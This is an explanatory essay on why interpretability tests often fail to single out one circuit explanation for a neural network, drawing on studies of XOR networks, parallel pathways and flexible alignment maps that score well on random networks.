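Even when an intervention works on every input, several incompatible explanations may predict that result. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

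They ran each circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A neuron's activation varies with the input, and the line between 0 and 1 can often be drawn in more than one place. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network where each might be running. They tested these places with interchange interventions, which replace some of the network's activations with those from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 places that passed every test, with at least one for each algorithm.

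These totals overstate the disagreement because they include cases where the same algorithm is placed in different neurons, or where circuits differ only by an unnecessary part. But there is still a real conflict, because two different algorithms both passed perfectly.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger but also learn many more tasks, so these experiments don't show which effect would be larger in them.

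There is some evidence from language models that separate sets of neurons can produce the same effect. Yavuz asked three small models questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to his enemy Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first step's question often made a model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Among the questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. A researcher who found only one of these subsets could have presented it as the mechanism.

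*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect that some circuits with few connections in common will produce almost identical outputs, which is that the number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the network. If the network's decision isn't close, the small differences in output don't change its answer.

In a study Mahale cites, Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs for a single task and found circuits that, unlike Mahale's, looked different but did the same computation.

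### Two pathways and identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if the available kind of evidence is enough, in principle, to single out its value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations. A researcher first specifies three things:

- the questions the explanation has to answer, and how much weight each one gets;
- the set of explanations under consideration;
- a measure of error.

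The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the set has the lowest average error. (The definition can treat trivial variants as the same explanation.)

The paper's two-pathway network, in which A and B each copy the input X and either is enough to make the output 1, has four possible circuits. Each circuit holds its missing components at 0. An intervention on a missing component therefore has no effect on what the circuit predicts. If X is 0 half of the time and 1 half of the time, the circuits make these errors:

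| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 50% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 17% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% | 17% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Standard tests of a circuit's accuracy use only the question in the first column. Three circuits score perfectly on it, so the task is not identifiable from these tests. Only the circuit with both components also scores perfectly on the other two questions.

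More data of the same kind cannot help the researcher choose between the three circuits in the first column, because none of them makes an error on ten inputs or on ten million. A larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around an error rate of zero for all three, and lowers the p-value when the researcher compares any of them with a random circuit.

Preferring small circuits leads to a worse choice in this example because it rules out the only circuit that passes on the full set of questions. The network is symmetrical, so no rule that treats A and B alike can distinguish between the other two circuits.

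A new kind of question helps. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it. Until a researcher finds a question that separates the remaining explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them. Here, the researcher would report that either pathway is enough and that the data fit both.

Large networks can have parallel pathways like these. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier research on Llama-2 7B in which several circuits wrote the answer at the same time. Some features that failed the ablation test in Pythia may therefore still be relevant, since removing one may change very little if another feature does the same job.

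Comparing networks by their behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 small networks all learned to track with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers tested every possible group of hidden units to find the smallest one that carried this information. That group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

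### Alignment maps that work on random networks

Interchange interventions distinguish the explanations in the two-pathway example, but they can be uninformative if the researcher has too much freedom in choosing what to swap. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm and trains an "alignment map" that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

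Researchers usually restrict the map to a linear function, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without this limit, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under some general assumptions. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input and that some set of activations in each layer can produce each possible output. A complicated enough map can then compute the algorithm's answer and set the activations so that the network outputs it.

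They tested this on Pythia models, using the task of naming the recipient of an object. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, for the order of the names. With a flexible map, the score was 100% for models with random weights. It was also high for two small trained models that had never learned the task. For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the score was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

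The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and that map could just memorise every input. But the experiments measured success on new prompts, so these maps did more than memorise their training examples. They may still fail on other kinds of prompts.

Linear maps gave more sensible results, with scores that rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only when it was fully trained. This is a practical reason to use them, but there is evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss these. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map should be and compare the problem to the unresolved dispute over how complex a probe should be. A comparison with random networks would at least expose the flexible map's failure, because it scores just as well on them.

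### Does an explanation have to be unique?

A realist holds that a network actually runs one particular algorithm. If many explanations pass the tests, the realist takes this as a sign that the tests are too weak, not that there is no right answer. The two-pathway example fits this view, because better questions reveal the full mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not reject realism, but points out that a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

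Pragmatists reply that an explanation only has to be useful, for example in predicting or controlling what the network does. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues argued that some interventions work by activating normally dormant pathways, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues answered, in part, that an explanation found this way can still predict and control the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues also mention classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

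That comparison works only for explanations that predict the same result for every experiment. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B predict the same behaviour on ordinary inputs, but if someone relied on the first and removed A to stop the behaviour, it would continue through B. The difference matters a great deal for this purpose, so a pragmatist has to say what the explanation is for and test it on that use.

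Controlling a network's answers is also, by itself, a weak test of an explanation. Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to control the answers of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. A pragmatist could accept such a map as a tool for steering a network's output, but not as evidence of how the network produces its answers without intervention.
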